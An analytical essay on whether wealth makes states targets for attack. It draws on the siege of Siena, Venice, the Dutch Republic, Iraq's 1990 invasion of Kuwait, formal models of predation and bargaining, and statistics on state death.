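Siena had been an ally of Emperor Charles V, who also ruled Spain, since 1525. In 1550 his representatives decided to build a citadel to control the city, and they tore down Siena's largest bastion, which had cost 2,000 scudi, to make room for it. In the summer of 1552 the citizens drove out the Spanish garrison, demolished much of the citadel and turned to France. They then hurried to strengthen the fortifications of the city and its territory.

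In 1977 the historian Judith Hook argued that this program ruined Siena, and Parker agreed that it contributed to the republic's end. In their view, spending on walls left Siena without money for troops when it needed them. Pessina disagrees, based on the republic's accounts. Montalcino and Chiusi, two of its subject towns, received 4,000 ducats each in 1553, and Lucignano had received 1,000 the year before. Other known grants were between 10 and 100 scudi. Earth ramparts were very cheap; a small earth bastion on the coast had cost 50 scudi in 1526.

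These grants add up to a little over 9,000 scudi, while Siena raised at least 50,000 for the war by borrowing from its citizens and selling public offices. At a typical wage of 3 scudi a month, 9,000 scudi would have paid 250 foot soldiers for a year. The first army that Charles V sent had at least 16,000 men. Building the walls took money from troops, but too little to change the result.

The actual cost was certainly higher, because towns, monasteries and householders paid for some of the work. In 1542 the treasury recorded about 400 scudi for fortifications, while the governing committee's minutes imply more than 1,000. If the 9,000 scudi were a fifth of the real total, the program would have cost nearly as much as Siena raised for the whole war, and Hook's argument would be much stronger. But Siena didn't pay for most of its soldiers. In April 1554 alone, France sent 80,000 scudi for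 their wages, more than Siena's total spending in its most expensive year.

### Hunger

The walls worked well against assault. In early 1553, 400 men held the hill town of Monticchiello for 18 days against the emperor's army. At Montalcino, 3,000 soldiers and civilians held out for 80 days against 14,000 men. The besiegers lost a fifth of their men and withdrew when an Ottoman fleet allied with France approached. *Scholarly study of war in 16th century*, a Christian Science Monitor review of the main book on Siena's defenses, by Simon Pepper and Nicholas Adams, notes that fortresses of this period were supposed to wear an attacker down rather than hold out forever.

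Cosimo de' Medici, the duke of Florence, then entered the war on the emperor's side. His army failed to take Siena by surprise in January 1554 and began to cut off its food. The French commander, Piero Strozzi, twice marched out to draw the besiegers away and find supplies. On August 2 the besiegers caught Strozzi and his roughly 14,000 men near Marciano. They killed some 4,000 and lost a few hundred, and after that nobody could relieve the city.

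Siena held out for almost nine more months. An assault on Christmas night failed. In January the besiegers fired about 260 shots at the walls in one morning, with little effect. But by March the daily bread ration for civilians had fallen from 15 ounces to 9 (about 250 grams). The defenders expelled people who couldn't fight, such as children and the old, and the besiegers refused to let them pass. History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555* puts the number expelled at 4,400. On April 17, 1555, with no bread left, Siena agreed to surrender.

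In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the walls came close to saturation against assault, but a besieged city could still run out of supplies before relief arrived. *Le spese per l'edilizia militare nei presìdi spagnoli* uses Siena as an example of how the outcome of wars in this period often depended on supply shortages or late relief.

### Who could afford the siege

The siege was expensive for the attackers. Pessina puts their army at 30,000 men. At 3 scudi a month per man, that is 90,000 scudi a month, or nearly 800,000 for the last nine months. The 1,400 professional soldiers left in the city would have cost about 36,000 over the same period, and the known grants for walls add 9,000. On these assumptions the besiegers spent about 17 times as much as the defenders, and more than eight times as much even if their army was half the size Pessina gives. If robbers had to outspend their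 victims by that ratio, most robberies would be unprofitable. Siena's whole budget in the early 1540s was about 27,000 scudi a year, so repaying the cost of the siege would have taken almost 30 years of the city's budget.

Cosimo had other reasons to attack. Strozzi was a Florentine exile and an enemy of Cosimo's family, and a French victory in Siena would probably have led to an invasion of Florence. Cosimo was also largely compensated for what he spent. Philip II, Charles's son, had to either repay Cosimo's war costs or give him Siena. In 1557 he gave him Siena but kept several ports for Spain.

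The 17 to 1 ratio also leaves out the field army that Siena needed to keep its roads open. Siena could afford its walls, but they were not sufficient without such an army, which it could not afford. France spent more than 5 million livres on its Italian campaigns from 1553 to 1555, nearly all of it on this war and much of it borrowed from Florentine exiles. That is over 2 million scudi, about 30 times what Siena spent in its most expensive year.

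In *The Utility of Fortifications in Early Modern Europe*, Parrott argues that fortresses could succeed only with an army able to relieve them, and that rulers of smaller states commonly made the mistake of building fortresses for prestige without paying for the army. The historian Thomas Arnold thinks fortresses did help small states, because they made up for a lack of soldiers and money. The siege of Siena supports both views. The city's walls gained it nine months, which would have been valuable if France had sent another army, but France had begun to treat Tuscany as a minor front. Florence, a much richer city, had held out against the emperor for about ten months in 1529 and 1530, and it also surrendered after losing its relief force.

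### Venice and the Dutch Republic

In December 1508 France, Spain, the emperor and the pope agreed to divide Venice's territory, and in May 1509 the French destroyed much of its army at Agnadello. Within weeks Venice had lost nearly all its mainland possessions. But the city stands on islands in a lagoon, so an army couldn't march on it or bring siege guns within range, and its fleet could still bring in food.

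Venice could also still pay soldiers. As Pezzolo explains in *Republics and principalities in Italy*, it had long made its citizens lend to the state, and its customs duties passed part of the tax burden to foreign merchants. Venice retook Padua in the summer of 1509 and held it against the emperor. Early in 1510 the pope, who now feared France more than Venice, made peace and then changed sides. The League of Cambrai had stayed together for about 14 months. Venice was never stronger than its enemies combined, but it held out until their alliance broke up, and by 1517 it had recovered most of what it had lost.

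The Dutch Republic fought Spain for most of the years from 1568 to 1648 and won its independence. It defended itself partly by flooding its own land. In 1574 the rebels cut the dikes around Leiden, and the flood forced the Spanish to leave and allowed boats to bring food to the starving city. In 1672 flooded fields stopped a French army at the edge of Holland, the richest province. The Dutch also had bastioned towns, which were expensive to defend. University of Oregon material lists 128,877 soldiers in the garrisons in 1629, though this probably includes most of the Dutch army.

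The republic paid for such numbers largely by borrowing. By the 1650s Holland could borrow at about 4%. A tax that brings in 1 million guilders a year can cover the interest on a debt of 25 million at 4%, but only 12.5 million at 8%, so halving the interest rate doubles what a state can borrow in an emergency. Spain had a much larger empire but repeatedly stopped paying its lenders, and in 1576 its unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp. The Dutch also had help from allies, including English troops in 1585 and, in the 1670s, Spain itself against France.

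Both survivors could bring in supplies by water, while Siena and Florence had no way to bring them in once besiegers closed their roads. Antwerp, a rich port with modern bastions, fits this pattern because it surrendered in 1585 after the Spanish blocked its river with a bridge. But an open sea route did not guarantee survival, since Ostend received supplies by sea for more than three years and still fell in 1604.

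### Division or weak arms

The main objection to using these cases is that the Italian states fell because of politics, not military weakness. Pepper describes a divided Italy that became a battleground for France and Spain, and Italian rulers often invited the foreigners in. Pessina blames Siena's fall on its government. In 1553, after the failure at Montalcino, the emperor's agents offered a truce that would have left Siena independent, with the pope and Venice supervising it. Siena's leaders and the French king refused because they expected to win. Siena then accepted Strozzi as commander, which broke a treaty with Florence and gave Cosimo a reason to attack. For decades, Siena's factions had been asking foreign powers for help against each other.

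Tilly (1994) gives more weight to outside pressure. France, Aragon and Venice began competing for land in Italy at the end of the fifteenth century, as artillery, fortifications and mercenary armies grew more expensive. Even well-governed small states would have found this hard to withstand.

The two explanations are compatible. Pessina defends Siena's army and walls but also says they were not designed for a war against a much stronger enemy and could not have won one. Politics determined whether Siena had to fight such a war, and relative strength then mattered a great deal to the outcome. Lucca, another small Tuscan republic, is the best evidence for the political view. It settled its internal quarrels, gave up larger ambitions and stayed on good terms with the emperor. Of the four Tuscan republics in 1500, only Lucca still existed in 1559. Even so, its safety depended on the emperor having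 no strong reason to take it.

With so few cases, nobody can say how much each cause contributed. Access to the sea, good credit or having far more money than Siena might each explain why Venice and the Dutch Republic survived. The cases also aren't independent, since the same great powers appear in nearly all of them. Statistical work on war finance and state survival covers many more states. These few cases still show that cheap, effective fortifications do not always save a state, since Siena fell despite them, and that a much stronger enemy does not always destroy a small rich state.

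Venice and the Dutch Republic both eventually fell. Venice's income from trade began to decline in the seventeenth century, and the Dutch also declined relative to larger countries. In the winter of 1794–95 the Dutch rivers and flooded fields froze, and a French army walked across them. Venice surrendered to Napoleon two years later without a siege.

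## Kuwait in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait, an oil state slightly smaller than New Jersey, on August 2, 1990, and conquered it in less than two days. A foreign coalition drove the Iraqis out seven months later. Siena, by contrast, had held out for months behind its walls but then lost its independence permanently.

### A rich country and an indebted one

The figures in the table come mainly from the CIA's *The World Factbook* (1990), the US Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) and the Library of Congress's Country Studies series. Both national income figures are rough calculations from military spending.

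| | Kuwait | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| National income | about $21 billion | about $36 billion |
| Military spending | $1.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Armed forces | about 20,000 | about 1 million |
| Combat aircraft | about 80 | more than 700 |
| Foreign investments or debt | more than $80 billion invested | about $80 billion owed |

Iraq's economy was less than twice the size of Kuwait's, but Iraq spent 11 times as much on its military, about 36% of its income compared with Kuwait's 5.8%. Iraq couldn't afford this, because its military budget was almost as large as its yearly oil revenue, and payments on its non-Arab debt would have taken more than half of that revenue. By mid-1990 it had enough cash for three months of imports. Kuwait's foreign investments, which the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait’s Assets in U.S. Are Vast, Hard to Find* put at over $80 billion, could have paid off all of Iraq's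 debts.

### Money, territory and fear

In January 1990 Iraq asked the emir of Kuwait to forgive $8 billion in loans from its war with Iran and to give it another $10 billion. The emir refused. Iraq also complained that Kuwait was lowering the price of oil by pumping more than its quota allowed, and that Kuwait had stolen $2.4 billion worth of oil from a field on the border. Iraq also wanted two Kuwaiti islands beside its route to the sea.

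Iraq's older claim to all of Kuwait explains less about the invasion. Iraq pressed the claim in 1961 but recognized Kuwait's independence in 1963. According to MERIP's *Why War* (1990), Iraq did not revive the claim until it invaded.

Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, uses captured Iraqi records to dispute the usual view that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, invaded for the money. He argues that Saddam expected the United States to dominate the world for about five years after the Cold War and feared that it would work with Israel during that time to bring down his government. By the summer of 1990, Saddam believed Kuwait was part of the plot and was keeping oil cheap to ruin Iraq. Until late July, the likelier plan was to seize only the islands and a strip of land 30 to 50 kilometers deep. Saddam then decided that taking the whole country would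 help him deter the United States and Israel.

Chardell has good evidence that the fear was sincere, since even Israeli military intelligence thought so. But the fear is hard to separate from the money, because the supposed plot worked through Iraq's oil income. Fear may explain the timing of the invasion and the decision to take all of Kuwait, while debt explains why Kuwait's oil policy looked like an attack. Wealth alone doesn't explain why Iraq chose Kuwait. Iraq also accused the United Arab Emirates of overproducing and owed money to other Arab states, but Kuwait was next door and weak. A poor Kuwait would still have had the islands, though Iraq would have had fewer grievances against it.

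### Eighteen hours

By August 1 Iraq had almost 140,000 troops near the border. Kuwait had put its forces on full alert after a threatening speech by Saddam on July 17, but a week later it cut the alert level to 25%, perhaps to reduce tension.

Three Iraqi divisions crossed the border at 1 a.m. on August 2. Special forces landed in Kuwait City by helicopter, and commandos came ashore to attack the emir's palace. The emir escaped to Saudi Arabia, but his brother died in the fighting. Iraq controlled the city by 7 p.m. and had troops near the Saudi border by midday on August 3. About 7,000 Kuwaiti soldiers also escaped to Saudi Arabia.

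Iraq captured nearly all of Kuwait's navy, most of its military transport aircraft and its main anti-aircraft missiles. It annexed the country on August 8. Counting its own fields, Iraq now held 20% of the world's oil reserves, according to History.com's *Iraq invades Kuwait*. But it could hardly sell the oil, because the UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq on August 6 and foreign navies enforced the ban. Iraq's own exports had gone mostly through Turkish and Saudi ports. Al Majalla's *How Iraq's invasion of Kuwait dealt a lasting economic blow* reports that more than 700 wells and other oil facilities had burned by the end of the occupation, and that the last fire went out in November 1991.

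### The money in London

Iraq could not reach Kuwait's foreign investments. Since 1953 Kuwait had invested surplus oil money through an office in London. During the occupation this office acted as the finance ministry of the government in exile in Saudi Arabia and sent it money, according to the Kuwait Investment Authority's *About KIA*. Al Majalla estimates that Kuwait spent about $17 billion of its fund on the liberation, its citizens and the government in exile. That estimate seems low, since Kuwait promised the United States $16 billion and other coalition members another $6 billion.

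In the profit test from the opening section, wealth held abroad lowers the share that an attacker can seize. If an owner worth 100 keeps 80 abroad and spends 10 on defense, robbery stops paying when the attack-cost ratio exceeds 2, rather than 10 with everything at home. Kuwait couldn't protect its main asset this way because the oil was in the ground. Its money abroad didn't protect its people either. Iraqi forces tortured and killed civilians, and about 850 Kuwaitis were still missing in early 1993.

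The investments were safe from Iraq, but Kuwait's access to them depended on the countries that held them. Western governments had frozen Kuwaiti assets after the invasion, so Kuwait's officials needed permission to use their own money. They relied on a letter of authority from the emir's government, apparently written during the invasion. According to the British Foreign Office (FCO) file *Hong Kong freezing of Kuwaiti and Iraqi assets* (1990), lawyers for the fund managers questioned the letter because it was improperly witnessed. British officials wanted to help Kuwait, so they raised the problem with its embassy. A less friendly government could have used the same defect to block the money. Governments also froze Iraq's foreign assets, but Iraq had no such help.

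The emir's escape probably mattered too. If the commandos had caught him and forced him to sign a different letter, banks and courts would have faced a much harder decision.

### Why others came

The Security Council condemned the invasion on the day it began. Five days later President George H. W. Bush ordered American forces to the Gulf, and the United States eventually sent about 540,000 troops, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Thirty other countries contributed units. On November 29 the Council authorized force if Iraq had not left by January 15. After five weeks of bombing, the coalition attacked on the ground in late February 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours.

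Kuwait's money did not prompt the first American decision to intervene. According to the GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), the United States began asking for contributions only in August and September 1990, and more than four fifths of the pledges came in early 1991. The prospect of payment may have helped win congressional approval for the war in January, because Congress pressed the allies to pay and debated at length before voting.

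The Department of Defense gives several reasons for the war. Iraqi troops were within reach of Saudi Arabia's oil fields, and Kuwait's wealth would have paid for more Iraqi weapons, including nuclear ones. An unpunished conquest would also have encouraged others. These reasons come from a government defending its own war, but other countries' payments support the oil motive. Japan and Germany, which depended on Middle Eastern oil and did not send troops, together paid $16.5 billion toward the war.

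The rule against conquest would probably not have brought a coalition to Kuwait's aid without the oil and the danger to Saudi Arabia. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, no coalition defended Iran, and Kuwait lent Iraq about $6 billion. Iran had oil too, but its new government was hostile to the West. The rule did make it easier for the Soviet Union and China to support condemning the invasion of Kuwait. The end of the Cold War also helped, because it allowed the United States to move an army corps from Germany.

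When Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961, Britain sent troops before any invasion, and Iraq backed down. In July 1990 Kuwait had no such protection, and American diplomats were telling Iraq that the United States took no position on the border dispute. A clear warning might have stopped Saddam, but a warning without troops might have changed nothing if Chardell is right that Saddam already saw the United States as an enemy and did not count on it to tolerate the invasion.

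### The bill

The war cost the United States about $61 billion. MEES's *Allied Contributions to the US War Effort Total $53.7bn* (1992) gives the Pentagon's final count of who paid.

| Payer | Billions of dollars, including goods and services |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 |
| Kuwait | 16.0 |
| Japan | 10.0 |
| Germany | 6.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1 |
| South Korea and others | 0.3 |
| Left to the United States | 7.3 |

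American officials worked out what the war was worth to each ally and asked for money accordingly. Diefenderfer and Howard recall in *How to Fund a War* (2011) that some colleagues called this "Operation Tin Cup". The war cost the American budget even less than the table suggests. *Lindsey is in the Ball Park* (House Budget Committee Democratic Caucus, 2002) puts the cost at $2.1 billion, because part of the $61 billion was equipment that the United States did not replace.

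Kuwait's $16 billion equaled 13 years of its prewar defense spending, but it was still a bargain, because Kuwait got the use of an army that American taxpayers had spent decades building. The $61 billion covers only the extra cost of fighting the war. The GAO's broader estimate, which includes about $50 billion for raising, equipping and maintaining the force, is over $100 billion.

Meeting Iraq's demand in January would have cost $18 billion, including $8 billion in loans that Iraq might never have repaid. Kuwait later promised $22 billion to the coalition and then had to rebuild. Early estimates of the rebuilding cost ran from $50 billion to $100 billion, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwait Promises Work for Britain*. So paying Iraq would have been cheaper if Iraq had then left Kuwait alone. It is doubtful that Iraq would have done so, because Saddam was telling other Arab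 leaders that he needed $30 billion from the Gulf, and Kuwait's money would have helped him keep the army he was threatening them with.

### An army to win or an army to delay

Kuwait could have bought more weapons. If it had spent the same share of its income on defense as Iraq, its budget would have been about $7.4 billion, more than half of Iraq's. It could even have matched Iraq's spending for about seven years by selling its foreign investments.

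Soldiers were harder to find. Kuwaitis filled only 20 to 30% of the military's posts, and most young men avoided conscription. Foreigners and stateless residents did much of the work. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, stopping the 140,000 Iraqis at the border would have taken about 47,000 soldiers, nearly three times the army Kuwait had. Iraq could then have sent more. Kuwait is also mostly flat desert, so Iraq may have needed less than a three-to-one advantage. *Gulf Security and the Gulf Arab Contribution* (Dees 1991) concludes that even the six Gulf monarchies together could not defend themselves, and that lasting problems such as manpower shortages and rivalries between them limited how far they could improve.

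An army that only had to delay Iraq is more plausible. *Liberating Kuwait*, a US Marine Corps history by Paul Westermeyer, describes how one Kuwaiti brigade at a road junction fought an Iraqi armored division throughout the first day. If the whole army had been on full alert and troops had held the one ridge north of the capital, Kuwait might have gained another day or two at almost no cost.

Kuwait would have had to hold for about a week to get any help and perhaps a month to get enough. The United States ordered the deployment on the fifth day of the invasion, after persuading Saudi Arabia to accept troops, and the first planes and paratroopers arrived soon afterwards. It had only a few warships in the area in late July and needed until the end of August to assemble three aircraft carrier groups and about five wings of combat aircraft, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Five Military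 Lessons of the Iraq Crisis*. Continued fighting might have sped up the American decision, but it could also have made Saudi Arabia more afraid to get involved. Having foreign troops already in Kuwait, as in 1961, would have been safer.

### Buying protection in advance

After the war Kuwait signed ten-year defense agreements with the United States, Britain and France. The American agreement covered the use of ports, stored equipment and joint exercises, but not permanent bases. American troops were nevertheless in Kuwait decades later. Saab (2022), in *Beyond Post-Desert Storm*, reports that Kuwait had been giving the United States about $200 million a year to help contain and stabilize Iraq, equal to a sixth of Kuwait's defense budget before the invasion.

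Kuwait also planned to spend about $9 billion in 1992 on new weapons and repairs. It wanted 30,000 soldiers but had 15,500 regulars in 2012, according to INSS (2012), an Israeli research institute. Even after losing the whole country, Kuwait relied on equipment and allies rather than a larger army. It kept a great deal of wealth abroad, and its wealth fund's London office managed $250 billion in 2023, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait wealth fund’s London arm manages $250 billion in assets*.

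No one has conquered Kuwait since, but the enemies of its allies have become a danger to it, as Iran's missile attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 showed. The arrangement also depends on the United States continuing to care about the Gulf. *The Changing Military Balance in the Gulf*, written in the years after the war, warned that the threats would grow if the United States and its allies weakened their presence.

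Protection can also cost more than an owner has. In 1990 Kuwait's foreign investments could have covered the entire $61 billion cost of expelling Iraq. If Iraq and the force needed to expel it had been ten times larger, and the cost had risen in proportion, they would have covered only about 13% of it. Kuwait would have needed allies willing to pay most of the cost. It had such allies in 1990 largely because of its oil and its position next to Saudi Arabia.

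## Whether riches attract attack: models and statistics

Siena and Kuwait are famous partly because they were attacked. Rich states that live in peace attract less attention, so a list of well-known victims makes wealth look more dangerous than it is. Economists have built models of predation (taking wealth by force instead of producing or buying it) that cover peaceful owners as well as victims. Statistics on many states provide a second check.

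### The price of being left alone

Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, divide resources between production, weapons for taking other people's property and fortifications for protecting one's own. They are mainly interested in when nobody chooses to make weapons, so that all property is secure. In a later article, Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, writes the share of a holding that its owner keeps as

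1 / (1 + θ × g/h)

Here g is the effort put into attack, h the effort put into defense, and θ how effective attack is relative to defense. If θ is 0.25 and both efforts are equal, the owner keeps 80%.

When two equal owners choose their efforts at the same time, each attacks the other a little and neither is fully secure. Their security doesn't depend on how much they own. But an owner who builds defenses first, where the attacker can see them, may prevent the attack. The table shows the owner's best choice under Grossman's formula, assuming that each unit of attack or defense costs the side making it one unit of wealth.

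| θ | Best spending on defense, for a holding of 100 | Share of the holding kept | Left after paying for defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100% | 90 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 100% | 75 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 63% | 31 |

When θ is 0.5 or less, the owner does best to deter every attack. Above that, full deterrence costs too much, and the owner does better to spend less and lose part of the holding. As in the profit test from the opening section, the attacker's wealth matters only if it pays for better methods, which would raise θ. Nobody seems to have known the actual value of θ. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of formulas of this kind.

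Grossman observes that most possessions and borders go unchallenged most of the time. Deterrence is one of his explanations. Another is that an attack may have a fixed cost. If organizing a raid costs 50, an owner with 40 is safe even without defenses. This protects owners whose wealth is small in absolute terms, so a consuming owner could lose the protection by growing richer. Laws and customs can also add to an owner's defenses, and people who expect to deal with each other again may leave each other's property alone.

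Relative wealth matters more when conflict continues for generations. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, model two families, one of which can prey on the other. While the predators are much poorer, the rich family does best to tolerate some theft. As the predators gain on it, the rich family's property becomes less secure, until one generation pays for deterrence. That generation then accumulates wealth more slowly than its parents did. An owner who consumes rather than saves might face the same decision without losing anything to theft, because other people save more.

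### Wealth as the means and as the prize

Dal Bó, Hernández-Lagos and Mazzuca (2021), in *The Paradox of Civilization*, ask how the first farming societies could grow rich when raiders surrounded them. In their model, a village divides its income between consumption, defense and investments such as irrigation canals. Raiders look at its defenses and its future income, then decide how hard to attack. The village keeps its land with a probability equal to the square root of

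κ × (spending on defense) / (next period's income)

where κ is the amount of defense that one unit of income buys. The probability can't exceed 100%. A village that spends 10, with a κ of 2.5 and a future income of 100, has a 50% chance. If its future income rises to 400 and it still spends 10, the chance falls to 25%. It has to spend 40 to get back to 50%. Wealth therefore attracts attack in this model, but it also pays for defense, and a village that always spends the same share of that income stays equally safe.

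Insecurity can still stop a village from becoming rich. Without raiders, the village would make any investment that returned more than it cost. With raiders, the model's equations imply that each unit invested has to return more than 4 units if κ is 1, more than 2 if κ is 2 and more than 1.33 if κ is 4. The village's initial income doesn't affect these thresholds. A rich village with weak defenses can buy more protection than a poor village, but it also attracts stronger attacks.

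A richer village may be better off though less secure. Suppose κ is 1 and the village starts with an income of 100. If investments return 5 for 1, its best plan gives it a 45% chance of keeping an income of 300. If they return 9 for 1, the chance falls to 33%, but the income rises to 500. Expected income rises from 134 to 167. An owner who cares mainly about surviving would not see this as an improvement.

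Dal Bó and colleagues illustrate the model with Egypt and Sumer. Deserts protected Egypt, and virtually none of its cities had walls. Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, had no such barrier, but it was productive enough to pay for walls, and virtually all Mesopotamian cities had them. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since both societies succeeded. Thucydides wrote that the early Greeks instead planted little, because an invader might take the crop.

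Song China was a rich state that was eventually conquered. Deng (2013), in *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127*, notes that scholars count the dynasty's first period among the most important in China's economic history. In 1127 the dynasty lost the north to invaders from Manchuria. The Scholar's Stage's *Striking It Rich in Ancient Times* describes how it stayed prosperous with only the half of China south of the Huai River. The Mongols finished conquering that half in 1279.

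The Song were the first to use gunpowder in war, so their military technology was not backward. St. Onge blames both defeats partly on paper money, which the Song also invented. If that is right, both their neighbors' envy and their own mismanagement of their wealth hurt them. The dynasty lasted 319 years, including 152 after it lost the north. Wealth may have helped it survive that long, though we can't tell how much from one dynasty.

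### Losing a holding without a war

An owner can also lose wealth through concessions. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide a territory. Each time, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war, and the loser of a war gets nothing. Land makes a state stronger, so every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon proves that the weaker state still doesn't fight, as long as the land can be divided finely enough and small transfers change the odds of victory only a little. This is because the stronger state keeps each demand just too small to be worth a war.

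The outcome depends on how strongly extra land improves a state's chances in war. Fearon calls a strong effect "offense dominance", but it is closer to what the exponent m measures in the ratio form, which is how much superiority raises the chance of winning. The table applies Fearon's equations to an owner with 10% of the territory whose rival makes the proposals. It assumes that a war would cost the owner as much as one year's income from the original holding, and that the owner values next year's income 5% less than this year's.

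| m | Owner's chance of winning a war | What happens to the holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | Grows gradually to about 49% |
| 1 | 10% | Shrinks by 0.025 percentage points a year and is gone after 400 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | Falls to 8.3% after one year and 4.7% after three, and is gone in the sixth |

At m = 0.5, the owner has a 25% chance of winning the whole territory, which is worth more than keeping the 10% it has. The owner's threat of war is therefore believable, and the rival gives up land to avoid war. At m = 2, the rival has 90% of the territory and a 98.8% chance of winning the rest, so the owner gives in, and each concession makes its position worse.

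The cost of fighting can hurt the owner or protect it. At m = 1, neither side would gain from a war, and the owner loses land only because the rival can exploit its fear of one. If the war would cost the owner twice as much, each slice is twice as large and the holding is gone in 200 years. The rival's costs can protect the owner, but only if the owner gets to make the proposals. For example, if m is 2 and a war would cost the rival one year's income from the whole territory, the owner's holding shrinks to about 5% and stays there, because seizing the rest by force would cost more than it is worth.

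Wealth that doesn't add to military power is much safer. In Fearon's comparison case, the two sides divide something that has no effect on their strength. If the numbers are the same as in the table and the owner's chance of winning a war stays at 10%, the owner gives up half a percentage point once and keeps 9.5% permanently. Investments abroad are probably closer to this case than a mountain pass or an arms factory, although an owner can sell them to buy weapons.

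War becomes possible when a small concession would suddenly change the odds of winning, for example because it includes a river crossing or high ground (Fearon mentions the Golan Heights). The stronger state would like to promise not to exploit its new position, but the weaker one has no reason to believe the promise. This applies when power is moderately unequal. But a very weak owner gives way peacefully, so a count of wars would miss its losses.

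*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) describes Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea as moves that leave the other side to concede or risk a major conflict. In the paper's model, the prospect of a more destructive war can encourage such moves, because each side expects the other to give up more to avoid it. Making contested land more valuable, for example by building settlements, can backfire because the owner then has more to lose in a war and becomes more willing to give up part of the land to save the rest. Defenses that reduce the damage of a war make the owner less willing to concede. A rich owner might therefore attract more demands by building another port in a disputed area, and fewer by building shelters.

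### What the statistics show

Oil allows a direct test of whether wealth attracts attack, because its distance from borders varies. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner measured the distance from each border to the nearest oil field and compared pairs of countries in the period after the Second World War. When only one of the two countries had oil and it was very near the border, conflict was more than three times as likely as when neither had any. When the oil was far from the border, the risk was not significantly higher than when neither country had oil.

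Oil seems to attract conflict when a neighbor could seize it without conquering the whole country. This result is more convincing than a simple comparison of rich and poor countries because governments can't choose where oil forms. But they can decide where to explore for it, and some borders may already reflect earlier disputes over it. The study also provides little evidence about wealth such as bank deposits or skilled workers, which an army can't seize by moving a border 20 kilometers.

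Over a longer period, money became more important for winning wars. Gennaioli and Voth (2014), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, use data from 374 battles and a model of how states respond to the cost of war. In their model, the threat of war discourages rulers from building strong states when money matters little. Once money becomes critical, internally cohesive states invest in their ability to raise taxes, while divided ones rationally drop out of the competition. They note that Europe had hundreds of small states and principalities in 1500 but only a handful of powerful, centralized ones by 1800.

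Rich societies did not necessarily win, because a government can spend only what it can collect. A divided city with wealthy merchants, such as Siena, may collect less than a poorer but united kingdom. In Fearon's model, m rises when resources matter more, which is bad for small states even if they grow. But some states disappeared without being conquered, because rulers also combined territories through marriage and inheritance.

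Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) provides the best-known count of states that disappeared. Of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, meaning that they lost control of their foreign policy to another state. About 50 of these deaths were violent, and nearly all of those happened by 1945, at a rate of roughly one every three years. If about 60 states existed at any one time, each faced an average risk of about 0.6% a year, or about one in four over 50 years. The risk varied widely, and Fazal found that states lying between two rivals, such as Poland between Germany and Russia, were especially likely to die. A rich state in a safe place could therefore have been more likely to survive than a poor one between two enemies.

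Since 1945, violent state death has almost stopped. Exceptions include North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, which a coalition reversed. The number of states roughly tripled in the same period, and many of the new ones were small and weak, so military power can't explain how all of them survived.

### Does conquest pay?

One explanation is that modern economies are hard to loot. Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquering an advanced economy brings in much less than it used to, because most of the value would be gone soon after the invasion. Its factories depend on parts and technology from other countries, foreign companies can take their investments elsewhere, and it is hard to force people to do work that depends on new ideas.

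Peter Liberman had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He found that ruthless occupiers, including Nazi Germany in Western Europe and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, extracted a great deal from industrial societies. Modern societies produce a large surplus, and the railways, telephones and records that make them productive also help an occupier control them. Occupiers who hesitated to use enough force did worse, as France did when it occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923.

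Brooks mainly answers that Liberman's cases come from a time when countries made most of their goods at home. That is a good reason not to apply them directly to a modern electronics industry, but it is less reassuring for owners of oil, farmland or ports. An occupier can sell oil without the cooperation of many engineers, but it needs buyers, and Iraq lost most of its buyers after it took Kuwait.

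The disagreement matters because the profit from a seizure depends on how much of the wealth survives it. If an owner spends a tenth of their wealth on defense, robbery stops being profitable above an attack-cost ratio of 8 when 80% of the wealth survives, and above 2 when only 20% does. Even if Brooks is right, this deters only attackers who want profit.

### Two small rich states

Luxembourg and Singapore are among the world's richest countries per person, and both have far larger neighbors. Luxembourg was neutral before both world wars, and Germany occupied it in both. It gave up neutrality and became a founding member of NATO in 1949. Its army is tiny, so its security depends almost entirely on its allies.

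Singapore relies much more on its own forces. Japan captured it from Britain in 1942, which showed that a distant protector might fail. After independence in 1965, it introduced conscription and built one of the best-equipped militaries in Southeast Asia. It has usually spent around 3% of its national income on defense. It also has a defense arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia, and lets American forces use its bases.

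These countries show that a small rich state can survive for decades without matching the strongest power. Nobody has tried to conquer either of them since 1945, so we can't tell from them which method works better. Both have also benefited from a period when conquest was rare.

### The rule against conquest

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other's territory. Fazal attributes much of the decline in state death to this rule and to American support for it. She also points out that strong states found they could replace another country's government instead of annexing its territory. An owner could lose a great deal that way without its state being counted as dead in the statistics.

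Nuclear weapons, growing trade and American military power could also explain the decline. All of them arrived or grew after 1945, so their effects are hard to separate. Kuwait's rescue doesn't settle the question, because oil was at stake as well as the rule.

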